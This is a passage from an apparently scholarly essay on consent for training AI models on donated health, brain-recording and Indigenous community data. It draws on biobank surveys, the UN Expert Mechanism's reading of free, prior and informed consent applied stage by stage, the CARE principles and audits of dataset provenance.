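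People also react when a new organisation becomes involved. James Frith, Britain's health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of the American data company Palantir was leading patients to opt out of sharing their National Health Service (NHS) data. About 60,000 more people had opted out in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). We cannot tell from this figure why each person opted out, but the minister's account fits the first condition: patients may trust a health service without trusting its contractor.

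The option to withdraw is useful only if researchers respect it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) complains that patients' choices about NHS records are "being worked around rather than honoured" in AI research. medConfidential campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, so its account is partisan, but donors can seldom check such a complaint themselves. Published papers are of limited help, since an analysis of 2,663 biobanks cited by Neamțu and colleagues found that 41% of publications that used a biobank failed to cite it.

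A community that delegates decisions about use to a company serving its own model knows who is deciding only at the start. Business customers then build products on the model, and users type far more requests than any committee could review. The company has to set and enforce rules for kinds of use, so the community would be relying on those rules. For the 500 hours of recordings, a contract could forbid the use of storytellers' voices in advertising, require regular reports on how customers use the model, and stop the company from transferring the weights without permission. A community might reasonably delegate on those terms. A usage policy that the company can rewrite alone offers much less protection, because the company sets its own limits.

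An open-weight model meets almost none of the conditions, and contributing to one is probably closer to a gift than to delegation. Fred asks one person to choose for him, whereas a community whose recordings help to train an open-weight model lets anyone choose how to use it, with no duty to report back. People can knowingly make such gifts, as when a writer puts a novel in the public domain, and nothing in Sheehan's argument makes that choice invalid. But the developer should then say plainly that it is asking for a gift, and contributors can give away only what belongs to them.

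Narrow models are an exception. If the developer released a small model that could only transcribe the community's language, its narrow abilities would limit what was at stake, even though anyone could download it. Someone might still use it to transcribe private conversations, but the community could consider that danger in advance.

### What donors say about unspecified uses

Surveys can test whether people who agree to unspecified research would also accept the particular studies it might include. In June 2014 an American team surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,599 adults. Tom Tomlinson and colleagues first reported the results in 2015, and *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) examined them in more detail. The researchers described an imaginary biobank that could use a donor's sample in any study it allowed. They called this "blanket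 consent", but it was a form of broad consent because a committee would review every study.

At first, 68% of respondents were willing to donate samples. The researchers then asked whether they would still donate "even if" scientists might use the samples in each of seven kinds of research. Willingness fell to 49.5% for research into safer and more effective abortion methods, 55.2% for patents and commercial profit, and 58.1% for a search for genes that make people more violent. It fell to 56.5% for research into vaccines against biological weapons, in which the government might develop such weapons itself. Growing human organs in pigs and tracing the evolution of ethnic groups reduced willingness by about four percentage points, while stem-cell research made no significant difference.

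Of the people who were willing at first, 70.4% refused in at least one of the seven cases, so only about one in five of all respondents agreed at the start and accepted every use. The researchers had picked uses likely to draw objections and had told respondents that some research might conflict with people's beliefs. The donation was also hypothetical. Real refusals might be much rarer, but a biobank could not safely treat general consent as consent to each of these studies.

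The results do not refute Sheehan's argument, because Fred can dislike liver and still autonomously let his companion order. But many respondents took back the delegation itself when they learned what it might include, so the information mattered to their choice. A biobank that can foresee controversial research should therefore mention it before asking for broad consent, even if it cannot say whether the research will happen. Likewise, a developer that expects its model to imitate voices should mention this before asking for broad consent.

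The same respondents also judged five consent policies, and De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations*, report the results. Broad consent in its plain form was unacceptable to 44%. Asking donors about every study did no better, with 43% finding it unacceptable and 45% calling it the worst of the five. Versions of broad consent with an added safeguard were less unpopular:

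- 28% rejected broad consent with a warning that some research might raise moral concerns.
- 29% rejected it with easy access to information about current projects and an option to withdraw.
- 35% rejected it with a list from which donors could exclude kinds of research.

The three safeguards resemble Sheehan's additions, except that the survey did not offer a vote. The researchers mentioned a drawback when describing most policies, such as the cost of contacting every donor, and this may have affected the answers. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that donors want either to have no further involvement or to be asked about each study.

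Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations, mostly for chronic and often rare diseases. Twelve of the 22 spoke in favour of broad consent as a way to reuse data, and several saw sharing as a way to give something back. But when they discussed the details, most did not want to consent without knowing the purpose of the research. They also disliked how long the permission would last. One representative suggested renewing it every five years, partly because AI might by then be able to identify people in data that seem anonymous today.

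The researchers interviewed members of organisations with their own patient registries, who had already decided whether to share data through those registries. If anything, that should have made them more open to broad consent than other patients. The researchers propose telling donors about studies through an app and letting them withdraw from particular ones. This approach borrows from dynamic consent, the main alternative to broad consent.

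Ethics committees often try to narrow the permission instead. In Ghana, one committee member told Tindana and colleagues that samples collected for malaria research should be used only in later studies related to malaria, not, for example, in HIV research. In Colombia, interviewees compared unrestricted consent to a "blank check" and wanted it limited at least to a subject area or a disease. They worried most that companies would profit from samples without returning any benefit. Even so, 15 of the 24 interviewees had approved a protocol that included broad consent.

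All these people were discussing medical research, which most of them valued, and nobody asked them about general-purpose AI. The objections to commercial profit and unstated purposes suggest that many would be less willing to contribute to a company's general-purpose model, but that is a guess until researchers ask people about such models.

### Old brain recordings in new models

In brain research, developers have already trained general-purpose models on medical data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* describes a public collection of seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital in the United States. The recordings, which date from the early 2000s, measure the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Developers have since used them to train several of the leading brain models. Emotiv, a company that specialises in neuromarketing and consumer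 wellness, trained on them in combination with its own data.

The patients were protected by accident, because older AI models needed labelled examples. An expert had to mark each stretch of a recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure", and a model trained on those labels could detect seizures and do little else. The data therefore stayed close to their original purpose, whatever the consent form allowed.

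A brain foundation model does not need labels, because it learns by predicting hidden parts of recordings, much as a language model predicts missing words. Developers can therefore combine recordings made for different purposes, and they train on far more data. A traditional epilepsy detector might use about 80 hours of EEG, while the developers of BrainWave, a general model, used more than 40,000 hours of brain recordings. Developers can later adapt such a model to tasks unrelated to seizures.

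The paper describes an imagined participant who agreed to unspecified future research. A team uses the participant's data to train a diagnostic model, which may be reasonable. The team then releases the model openly so that companies can build clinical tools with it. A surveillance firm downloads the model and turns it into a product that monitors employees' stress and attention. The paper argues that neither the participants nor the academic developers could reasonably have anticipated this last use.

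For patients who gave their data decades ago, that is surely right. Developers today are in a different position, because the paper has now described the danger. The older consent terms may also settle more than the example suggests. Some forms covered "future research on health and disease", which is broad but excludes a workplace monitor. In that case the fault would be exceeding the consent, which an open release makes easy. Forms that also allowed commercial use are harder to interpret.

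For new recordings, the paper recommends that consent forms replace vague references to future research with an explicit warning that the data may be used to train general-purpose models, which may later be adapted to unknown uses, including commercial and non-clinical ones. For old datasets, developers should check the original terms and avoid data whose terms did not anticipate such training, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a strong justification. If they combine datasets with different terms, they should follow the strictest terms for now.

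Under the strictest-terms rule, a single dataset that forbids commercial use would restrict the whole model, however small its share of the training data, so many developers would probably leave that dataset out. But the alternative is to treat one group's permission as if it covered everyone. The paper also advises developers to control access to a model when its abilities or risks are uncertain, even if this prevents some beneficial uses. Somebody could then at least refuse the workplace monitor.

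### Whether consent is the right test

Some bioethicists think consent receives too much weight in this debate. When the risk to each person is low and the public benefit is high, they would ask whether the research is safe and worthwhile instead of whether every person agreed to it. Some go further and argue that people have a moral duty to make their stored health data available, because research on such data improves diagnosis and treatment.

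There is a good practical case for this view. Renewing consent is slow and expensive, and researchers lose data when people do not renew it. For rare diseases, losing data from a few patients can matter a great deal. Committee members in Colombia believed that scientists could not have developed COVID-19 vaccines so quickly without existing biobanks and data repositories.

A consent requirement can also make a collection less representative. In the American survey, 71% of white respondents were willing to donate under broad consent, compared with 49% of Black respondents. A biobank that recruited at those rates would have too few Black donors, and the medicine developed from it might serve Black patients less well.

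De Vries and colleagues reply that donors care about more than the risk of harm. Donors also have what the researchers call "non-welfare interests", which are moral, religious or cultural concerns about what others do with their donations. Members of the Havasupai Tribe, for example, were angry to learn that scientists had used blood given for diabetes research to study schizophrenia. Ignoring such concerns can also destroy the public benefit. In Texas, more than 5 million blood samples routinely taken from newborn babies by the state were destroyed after parents sued over research on them.

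The lower willingness of Black respondents can also support either side. Asking for consent may leave a collection with less data from Black people, but people who distrust researchers have more reason than others to want to be asked. Using their data without their consent would fill that gap but might deepen their distrust.

The public-benefit view is strongest for something like a cancer registry, where the purpose is clear and an independent body can compare the risks with the benefits. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model. The risk may not be low, since a recorded voice can identify its speaker even after the name is removed from the file. With brain data, a company might work out from a model that one of its customers had taken part in an epilepsy study. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of inference on other models trained on brain images and EEG, though not yet on brain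 foundation models.

The benefit is just as uncertain, because the same model might help diagnose a disease and monitor office workers. Anyone who justifies training by its public benefit instead of by consent still has to estimate the value and danger of uses that nobody can yet name. A hospital could make a reasonable estimate if it trained a model for diagnosis and had an independent committee approve each new use, but a developer that planned to release the weights could not.

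## Free, prior and informed consent, applied stage by stage

If the community that holds the 500 hours of recordings is an Indigenous people, the developer has to meet a stricter standard than a biobank does. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) leaves little room for agreeing once to any later use, and only the people as a whole can give it.

### Where the standard comes from

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, mentions FPIC in six articles. Governments may not relocate an Indigenous people (Article 10) or store hazardous materials on its land (Article 29) without FPIC. They must also consult the people to obtain its consent before adopting laws that may affect it (Article 19) or approving projects on its land (Article 32). Article 11 promises redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property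 taken without FPIC, and Article 28 does the same for land.

The Declaration's drafters did not have training data in mind. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples control over their heritage, including oral traditions, but does not mention FPIC, so applying the standard to recorded stories requires interpreting the Declaration. The fullest interpretation is *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The Mechanism advises the UN Human Rights Council, and its studies do not bind states or companies. The 2018 study treats the Declaration's articles as examples of when FPIC applies, not as a complete list, and derives the standard from rights in existing treaties, chiefly self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination.

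The Mechanism cites a rule of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private businesses. The rule requires FPIC for projects that make commercial use of a people's cultural heritage, including its knowledge. It would plausibly cover a company that put the recorded stories into a commercial model, but only if the lender finances that company.

### What each word demands

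For consent to be "free", the Mechanism rules out manipulation as well as threats, and also consultations that restrict a people's access to existing services. A developer would break this rule if it offered to keep the language in its translation app only in return for the recordings. The people must be able to choose its own representatives, which can be difficult, and to help set the methods, timetable and place of the talks. A company that sends a finished contract with a two-week deadline has made most of these choices itself. The people should not feel compelled to join the talks or to continue them.

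"Prior" means before any other decision that allows the proposal to go ahead. The sponsor has to involve the community while it is still designing the project, and give the community enough time to study the information and decide in its own way. Many requests for AI training data would come too late by this measure. If a developer has already fixed its budget, training schedule and plan to release the weights, the community has little left to influence.

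To meet the "informed" requirement, the sponsor must give accurate information in a language the people understand. This must cover the project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, the reasons for it, the benefits on offer and "all the potential harm and impacts that could result". The Mechanism takes this list partly from guidelines by UN-REDD, a UN programme on deforestation. Unlike the Nuremberg Code, the Mechanism does not limit disclosure to what one could reasonably expect. Read literally, the list requires information that no developer of a general-purpose model, and few mining companies, could supply.

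A workable reading would require the two sides to identify every harm that either can foresee after a serious effort. Both must make that effort, because the Mechanism expects Indigenous Peoples to point out harms that the sponsor has missed. It also wants their institutions to have the resources to handle technical questions without losing their independence. For the recordings, the developer might pay for an engineer whom the community chooses.

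James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, has stressed that consent is more than a "yes" to a decision someone else has already made. It usually has to be in writing, signed by a legitimate authority, with a record of disagreements and conditions. A people may refuse because the project is against its interests, because the process was flawed or because it distrusts the whole exercise. It may also refuse for the time being and propose an alternative.

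The hardest requirement for AI developers is that the people must be able to consent to each relevant aspect of a project. In the Mechanism's view, a general statement that does not expressly acknowledge the project's phases, or its entire scope or impact, does not meet this standard. Consent must also be "ongoing", with opportunities for review and renewal that the parties set in advance.

These demands rule out much of what biobanks call broad consent. Sheehan argued that a donor can validly let someone else choose the studies. A people could likewise leave later decisions to a board of its own, because the people would still be deciding. If it left those decisions to the developer, it would be signing the kind of general statement that the Mechanism rejects.

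### Veto, or a duty to seek agreement

Governments and Indigenous Peoples have long disagreed about what happens when a people refuses consent, and both can cite the Declaration. Articles 10 and 29 forbid certain acts without consent, while Articles 19 and 32 direct states to consult "in order to obtain" it, which some governments read as a duty only to seek consent. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration in 2007, partly because they feared it would give Indigenous Peoples a veto, though all four later endorsed it.

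The Mechanism dislikes the word "veto" and thinks the argument over it undermines the legitimacy of FPIC, but its own position is fairly close to a veto. It requires consent for any measure likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources, and accepts weaker forms of participation when less is at stake. A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and must prove that limiting the people's rights is necessary and proportionate, and serves the human rights of society as a whole. The Mechanism quotes Anaya's view that a "mere commercial purpose" is not a valid public objective.

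Courts differ on when consent is mandatory. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires it in three situations: displacement, the storage of toxic waste and a threat to the group's existence. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that once a community has established its right to control land, nobody may use the land without its consent. But the court let the government override a refusal under strict conditions, including that the action must not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. In the case of the Sámi reindeer herder Jovsset Ánte Sara, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the Parliament had not consented. The Mechanism worries that rulings like this will discourage peoples from taking part at all.

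The dispute hardly affects the community if it holds the only copies of its recordings, since it can refuse by not sharing them. The dispute becomes important when an archive, a university or a website has copies. It also matters for lawmaking. A law that lets companies train models on people's data without asking is a legislative measure, so under Article 19 a government should first seek the consent of any Indigenous people the law may affect. The Mechanism points out that laws meant for everyone can affect Indigenous Peoples in ways they do not affect others. Finland and Sweden, where many Sámi live, are among the states negotiating the EU's Digital Omnibus. It is debatable whether the Omnibus's rules on AI training affect the Sámi enough to require FPIC, but it is a fair question for both governments.

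### From land to data

The Mechanism turned to data seven years later in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, submitting the final version to the UN Human Rights Council in August 2025. That version says anyone who collects data on Indigenous Peoples should follow FPIC across the whole range of their rights. It extends data governance, including individual and collective consent, to the reuse of data and to generative AI systems. The Mechanism also wants Indigenous sovereignty to cover algorithmic models and AI systems built from the data. This is a much larger claim than control over the files because it gives a people an interest in the model weights.

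The study also requires collectors to tell peoples the purpose and methods of the collection and the potential uses of the data. Namibia already consults Indigenous communities about the purposes of data collection, who will own the data and how others might use them later. This works reasonably well for a census, because a statistics office can list most of the likely uses. The Mechanism does not explain what a collector should do when it cannot list those uses, and it does not discuss separate consents for pre-training, fine-tuning or the release of weights.

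The final text differs from the Mechanism's May 2025 draft in ways that affect AI. The draft called for FPIC "at all levels", a phrase the final text leaves out. The omission probably makes little difference, since the final text still covers reuse and generative AI. The Mechanism also dropped a call for strict regulations requiring AI systems to recognise Indigenous data, but added a call for the return of data taken in the past.

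States have not committed to any of this. An October 2025 draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Council (2025) only "takes note" of the study, which in diplomatic language neither endorses nor rejects it.

In 2026 the Mechanism held a panel on AI, which the United Nations transcribed automatically. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that Indigenous rights, including FPIC, must apply throughout the life of an AI system. A representative of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, wanted engineers to build FPIC into technical standards from the start instead of adding it after a dispute. The speaker for the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions called for Indigenous participation from the earliest stages of design and data collection. She said that extracting knowledge without FPIC could be a form of digital dispossession.

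Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University similarly argued in the UN magazine *UN Chronicle* (2026) that developers must build consent into design, deployment, evaluation and revision. They were giving their own views, not the UN's.

There is broad agreement that one signature at the start is not enough, but nobody on this list described how a people could consent to a use that the developer cannot name. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University, was more sceptical than the other panellists. She said that people who use the term "data sovereignty" scarcely agree on what it means, that the standards in Canada and the United States are guidelines without legal force, and that it was unclear whether anybody has a right to refuse AI.

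FPIC is easier to apply to AI when a company wants to build a data centre, because a data centre on an Indigenous people's land is a land project under Article 32, whatever the models inside it do. Storslett described data centres and the mining connected with them as a growing pressure on Sámi territory.

### Consent in phases

A mining company also doesn't know at the outset how much ore it will find or whether digging will pollute a river, so it explores first. Under the Mechanism's rule on phases, a people can agree to test drilling and wait for the results before deciding about a mine. The agreement should state the project's duration and potential impacts, set out how the parties will settle disputes, and include opportunities to renegotiate terms and licences. If the company later wants a second pit, it has to ask again, because the people has not agreed to one. The people never has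 to judge the whole project at the start, provided the company stops before each new phase and waits for an answer.

Model development also has separate stages. A developer can copy recordings without training on them, train a model without deploying it, and deploy it without releasing the weights. Like a mining company, the developer can stop between stages, but it can't recall the weights once it has released them.

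FPIC can cover irreversible acts, such as building a dam that permanently floods a valley. The Mechanism asks sponsors to disclose a project's reversibility, which would make little sense if a people could agree only to reversible projects. But a dam has a known operator, who can lower the water, repair some of the damage and pay compensation for the rest. After a model's weights are released, no single party can limit, repair or compensate for the harm done by every copy.

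The parallel also has weaknesses before release. A mining company needs the land at every phase, so the people can see the lorries and block the road. A developer needs the recordings only until it has copied them, and after that the people have to rely on contracts and on reports about work they can't see.

A people that refuses a mine after exploration doesn't stop projects elsewhere, but one that refuses deployment after its recordings have gone into pre-training blocks a model trained on everyone else's data as well. If 20 peoples contribute recordings and each independently has a 95% chance of approving deployment, the chance that all 20 approve is about 36%. With 100 peoples, it is about 0.6%. Few developers would pay for a large training run on those terms. A people that alone refused would come under heavy pressure to agree, so its consent might no longer be free.

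A developer can largely avoid this problem by pre-training a general model without the recordings and adding them only in fine-tuning. A refusal then stops only the fine-tuned tool. However, the general model learns little of the language, which might disappoint a community that wanted its language in the main product.

The nearest equivalent to test drilling is a pilot. The developer could use a computer that the community controls to train a small model on some of the recordings, then let storytellers hear the model imitate them. They would learn more from that than from a written warning. But larger models can acquire abilities that small ones lack, so a pilot cannot reveal everything a full-sized model might do with the same stories.

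### The recordings at each stage

A developer can explain nearly all of the collection stage in advance, because it knows which files it wants, where it will store them, who will listen to them and when it will delete them. The community can limit permission to copying and transcription, exclude restricted stories, require that its own speakers do the transcription, and forbid training for now. It can also refuse to digitise some knowledge at all, a choice that Miole and Park think AI policy should respect. Consent at this stage can be prior and informed if the developer asks early enough. Someone could still steal the files, but the community can understand that risk and ask for better security.

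Pre-training is harder, because the developer cannot list every use. The developer can easily ask for consent before training, and it can tell people that it knows no reliable way to remove the stories from the model except retraining without them. Whether people can be sufficiently informed depends on what else the permission allows.

If the community agrees to training and everything that follows, it is agreeing to uses that nobody has described. It could instead agree to training on condition that nobody uses the model, except to test it, until the community makes a second decision. The developer would then have much less to disclose, because most of the unknown uses would come after the second decision. The agreement would also have to cover internal use, since a company can use a model before releasing it. This arrangement could meet the standard for a model made mainly for the community.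 The developer of a general model with many contributors would probably reject it, for the reasons given above.

Fine-tuning is the easiest kind of training to explain. The general model already exists, so the developer can test it before training it on the recordings. The purpose can be narrow, such as transcribing the language for a school. Speakers can try a prototype, correct it and decide whether they want the finished tool. Developers can store some kinds of fine-tuning as a small separate file of weights, which the community could keep and later withdraw without affecting the general model.

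By deployment, both sides know much more than at the start. The developer can show how well the model speaks the language, how often it invents customs and how closely it copies particular storytellers. The community could approve a language course but refuse a general voice service, forbid advertising and political messages, and set a date for review. It could also require the company to suspend any unexpected use until the community has considered it. If the recordings went into pre-training, these test results come too late to inform the decision to train, but they can still inform the decision to deploy. The Mechanism's insistence on phases is useful because each consent only has to come before the act it covers.

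When the developer proposes to release the weights, it can still ask beforehand and explain that it will lose control of the model. But the people's consent could not be ongoing. The developer might review the decision with them after a year, but by then a refusal could stop only further releases. The people might accept this for a small transcription model with few possible uses. For a general-purpose model, no statement could describe the entire scope or impact of the release, so the consent would fail the Mechanism's test.

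The developer could offer to release a version trained without the recordings. It would need to decide this before pre-training, or pay for a second training run. The community should therefore ask about release at the first meeting, years before anyone might upload the weights.

### Data that developers have already taken

Suppose a university archive put 40 hours of the stories online in 2009, and several developers have since scraped them. The storytellers may have agreed to let a linguist record them, but the community never agreed to let anyone train models on the recordings. Storslett told the panel that many models learn from data collected from open sources, so cases like this are probably common. Even if the community had posted the stories itself for its children to hear, that would not have given developers permission to train on them.

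Once a developer has trained a model without permission, consent to that training can no longer be prior, even if the people says yes now. The people can forgive the developer, or accept a payment and drop its complaint, but it would then be settling a dispute over past training.

Consent sought afterwards can still cover future acts. The developer has yet to decide whether to keep its copy, use it in the next model, pass the dataset to another company or build a voice product from it, and the people can consent to or refuse each of these before it happens. Developers replace their models often, so keeping the stories out of later ones could matter a good deal, even though a refusal would not remove them from existing models or from weights that others have downloaded.

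It is hard to answer such a request freely, because the developer already has the stories and the people may conclude that saying no would change nothing. They might then accept poor terms because the alternative seems to be no terms at all. The developer could reduce this pressure by suspending its use of the recordings during the talks and promising to delete its copies if the people refuse. Without such a promise, the developer is asking the people to approve a decision it has already made, and Anaya's objection applies.

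The people also has to learn what happened before it can answer. A developer may not know that its dataset contains the stories, especially if its software cannot recognise the language. The developer would have to search for them, and the people might have to help by revealing more about its language and culture to the company that took the stories.

Article 11 of the Declaration provides for redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without FPIC. In the final version of its data study, the Mechanism extends this to data. It treats restoring control over data taken without consent as a way to redress historical injustice, and asks states, museums, archives, universities and other public and private bodies to return Indigenous data they have acquired.

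An archive that sends the community a copy of its recordings still has the originals, unlike a museum that gives back a ceremonial drum. Every developer that scraped the recordings still has them too. The return would give the community access to its stories, which may matter greatly if it had lost its own copies. To restore the community's control as well, the archive and the developers would have to delete their files or let the community decide who may use them.

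### Whether FPIC can permit open-ended training

Some will conclude that FPIC cannot cover open-ended training and that peoples and developers need a different standard. FPIC grew out of projects with a known place and sponsor, and effects that could be studied. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. If peoples insist on FPIC and developers cannot meet it, developers may leave their languages out, which would be a real loss. Storslett said AI could keep Sámi languages accessible where few people have the necessary expertise. The speaker from the International Telecommunication Union cited assessments that training data poorly represent the languages or cultures of up to 4 billion people, which makes AI systems less reliable for them. A people might reasonably prefer broad consent, with its own board ruling on later uses, to a standard that keeps it out.

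Others will conclude that FPIC rightly forbids training that nobody can adequately explain. The Mechanism accepts defects in the process, including incomplete information, as a good reason to withhold consent. We would not excuse a company from describing a dam's effects just because it had chosen a design that made them hard to predict. AI developers also choose how general to make a model and whether to release it. The prohibition also covers only the use of this people's stories for open-ended training. A developer could still train on other data or use the stories for something it can describe.

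This second conclusion fits the UN texts better. A developer's inability to meet a standard does not by itself justify relaxing it, particularly when the developer could ask for less. But the conclusion would go too far if it also stopped a people from doing what it wants with its own stories. FPIC exists to protect peoples from decisions by outsiders. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network that promotes Indigenous control of data, says in its primer *Indigenous Peoples’ Rights in Data* (2023) that the right to consent includes the ability to "assess risks and accept potential harms". A people whose language has few speakers left might debate the dangers in its own institutions and still decide to give its stories to an open-weight model.

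That would be a legitimate act of self-determination, and the developer could accept the stories, but it could not honestly claim afterwards that the people had given FPIC to every use. If a company then built a synthetic storyteller to sell insurance, the people would still be entitled to object, though they would have little power to stop the company. Their grandchildren would be in the same position. The Mechanism expects a people to weigh the interests of future generations when deciding, and those generations would have the most to lose from a release they could not reverse.

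## The CARE principles and control after collection

FPIC applies when someone proposes to do something, such as train a model on a community's stories. The CARE principles apply to the data themselves, including data that outsiders collected long ago. They give the people concerned an authority over the data that continues after collection. A people with this authority would not have to foresee every use of a model, because it could respond to each use as it appeared, but it would need a practical way to make a developer comply.

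### An answer to the rules for open data

In 2016 a group of scientists published the FAIR principles, which aim to make research data findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. FAIR data need not be public. The principles, as worded in the UK Data Service's *FAIR and CARE principles*, allow for an authorisation step before access and call for a clear licence and detailed provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. But FAIR does not settle who should grant access or write the licence, so an archive could make the community's stories fully FAIR without telling the community. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that such rules promote sharing while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

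This omission matters because outsiders hold most Indigenous data, as *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper, the first formal publication on CARE, describes a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. Participants compared mainstream frameworks with Indigenous ones, such as the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) that First Nations in Canada created in the 1990s. Both sets dealt with the data, but the Indigenous frameworks put more emphasis on people and purpose. The participants thought FAIR handled the data well enough, so they drafted a companion about people and purpose, which came out in 2019.

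### The four principles

Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* lists three sub-principles for each CARE principle. Under Collective benefit, governments and institutions must support Indigenous communities in using and reusing data for their own development (C1). Data should help communities plan services and judge policies that affect them (C2), and communities should share fairly in any value that others create from the data (C3). Locking away the 500 hours of recordings would not fully satisfy CARE, because a community gains little from stories that its members cannot search.

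Under the principle of authority to control, Indigenous peoples have rights in both their knowledge and their data, including individual and collective rights to free, prior and informed consent (A1). They are entitled to the data they need to govern themselves (A2), which would matter if a university held the only copy of the recordings. They may write their own rules for stewardship and access (A3).

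Under the Responsibility principle, anyone who works with the data must build relationships of respect and trust, as the Indigenous people concerned define these (R1), help the community acquire data skills and equipment (R2), and provide resources for producing data in Indigenous languages and worldviews (R3). They must also publish evidence of how their use of the data supports the people. The developer of a general-purpose model could report what it had paid for or taught, but would find it much harder to show what the recordings had contributed to the model.

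The Ethics principle makes the people's rights and wellbeing the main concern throughout the life of the data. The people themselves should assess harms and benefits (E1), and ethical processes must include their representatives and address imbalances of power (E2). E3 is titled "For future use".

### Limits on secondary use

Under E3, those who govern data should consider "potential future use and future harm" in light of the community's values. The metadata (descriptive information stored with the data) should record the data's provenance and purpose and "any limitations or obligations in secondary use", including issues of consent.

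Considering future uses means forecasting them, so it misses uses that nobody foresees. Limits in metadata can cover those uses if the community lists what is permitted and requires permission for everything else. For example, the metadata could permit transcription and language teaching, and require anyone with another purpose to ask first. An archivist who wrote such a rule in 2009 would have covered general-purpose models without having heard of them. Metadata that only forbid particular uses, such as advertising, political messages and voice imitation, allow any use that nobody thought to list.

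E3 does not recommend one of these wordings over another. A community that worries about unforeseen uses should prefer the list of permitted uses, but someone then has to answer every request, and a linguist with a harmless project has to wait.

Even a rule requiring developers to ask the community first would apply to a general-purpose model only once, before training. If the community agreed, the metadata would stay with the recordings, so people who later used the model would never see it. To control those uses, the community would also need a contract covering the model.

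### Continuing authority

CARE includes FPIC under A1, and the UN Expert Mechanism wants consent to be ongoing. The common description of FPIC as a one-time decision and CARE as lasting authority is therefore useful, but it slightly overstates the difference.

FPIC and CARE differ more clearly in what starts the process. Under FPIC, a people waits for a sponsor to bring a proposal. Under CARE, a people can make rules for their data at any time, and a museum that holds the data owes them access to it and a part in looking after it, even if the museum plans nothing new.

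A community that keeps authority over its data after collection also needs less foresight when it consents, provided it can find out how the data is being used and end that use. If it discovered a synthetic storyteller selling insurance, it could order the company to stop, even if nobody had mentioned insurance when the community agreed to training.

Control after collection works for harms that develop slowly. But a fraudster with a cloned voice can empty a relative's bank account in an afternoon, and once a model has told a restricted story to the wrong audience, no order can undo the disclosure. The community still has to anticipate and prevent quick or irreversible harms. For other harms, it has to learn of the use and have some means of stopping it, which it lacks once a developer has released the model's weights.

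### How training data lose their origins

A condition on the use of a recording is usually stored separately from it, in a catalogue entry or on a web page, so it can be lost at any step in building and sharing a dataset. A program that collects audio from the web may save only the sound and a transcript. Someone then cuts the sound into short clips, removes the noisy ones and merges the rest with other datasets. Someone else may republish the merged collection under a new licence.

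Training completes the separation because it does not tie a condition to what the model learns. Even if a developer included the condition's text in the training data, the model would learn it like any other text.

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reports that people often neglect or lose provenance when they build "datasets-of-datasets" from hundreds of smaller ones. Various tools record parts of this provenance, but the researchers found no complete system.

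*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Of the licences it checked on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the site's version was often more permissive. On popular hosting sites, over 72% of the licences were unspecified. Returning to the original papers and code reduced that share to 30%, so much of the missing information still existed, but recovering it took legal experts and a lot of manual work.

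People had deliberately assembled these datasets for training, so material scraped for pre-training is probably in worse order. Longpre and a larger team later examined nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets in 608 languages and found that developers had turned overwhelmingly to web-crawled, synthetic and social media sources such as YouTube.

The 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues is also the likely origin of a much-repeated claim that researchers identified over 1,800 AI training datasets containing Indigenous cultural content in 2023. Inter Press Service's *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025) makes this claim without naming a source. The audit covered "1800+" datasets, but Mahari and colleagues chose them because they were widely used, not for any Indigenous content, so the total cannot support the claim.

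A developer could pool data without losing its provenance by keeping an index that links each clip to its source and conditions, and checking the index before each training run. It could then tell the community whether it had used the recordings and leave them out of the next run. The index could not show which of the model's outputs depended on the recordings. Developers lose track of their data's origins largely because keeping good records takes time and money, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to trace every output back through the weights.

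### Labels and a provenance standard

Traditional Knowledge Labels let a community add its own conditions to material that others may legally own. A community can use a label to state, for example, that a story belongs to a particular season or that it has not agreed to commercial use. The labels come from Local Contexts, an organisation co-founded by Jane Anderson of New York University. Anderson had worked for Indigenous organisations in Australia and had seen outsiders gain copyright in Indigenous photographs, films and sound recordings, according to the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world’s* (2025).

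The labels have no legal force of their own and depend on the institution that holds the material to respect them. The Smithsonian Institution, which runs many US national museums, adopted a directive in 2019 that recognises some digital items as sensitive. Carroll and colleagues quote its description of items that may be the private domain of certain clans, or may require "an appropriate level of knowledge to view and understand". A curator who sees a label on such an item can restrict access to it, but a web scraper will usually copy the item regardless.

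To make such information easier to preserve, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, published its *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* in November 2025, more than five years after approving the project (IEEE, 2025). The document explains how to describe the provenance of Indigenous data and embed it digitally, so that users can identify the data in the long term and connect them to a people and a place. It covers historical collections as well as new data.

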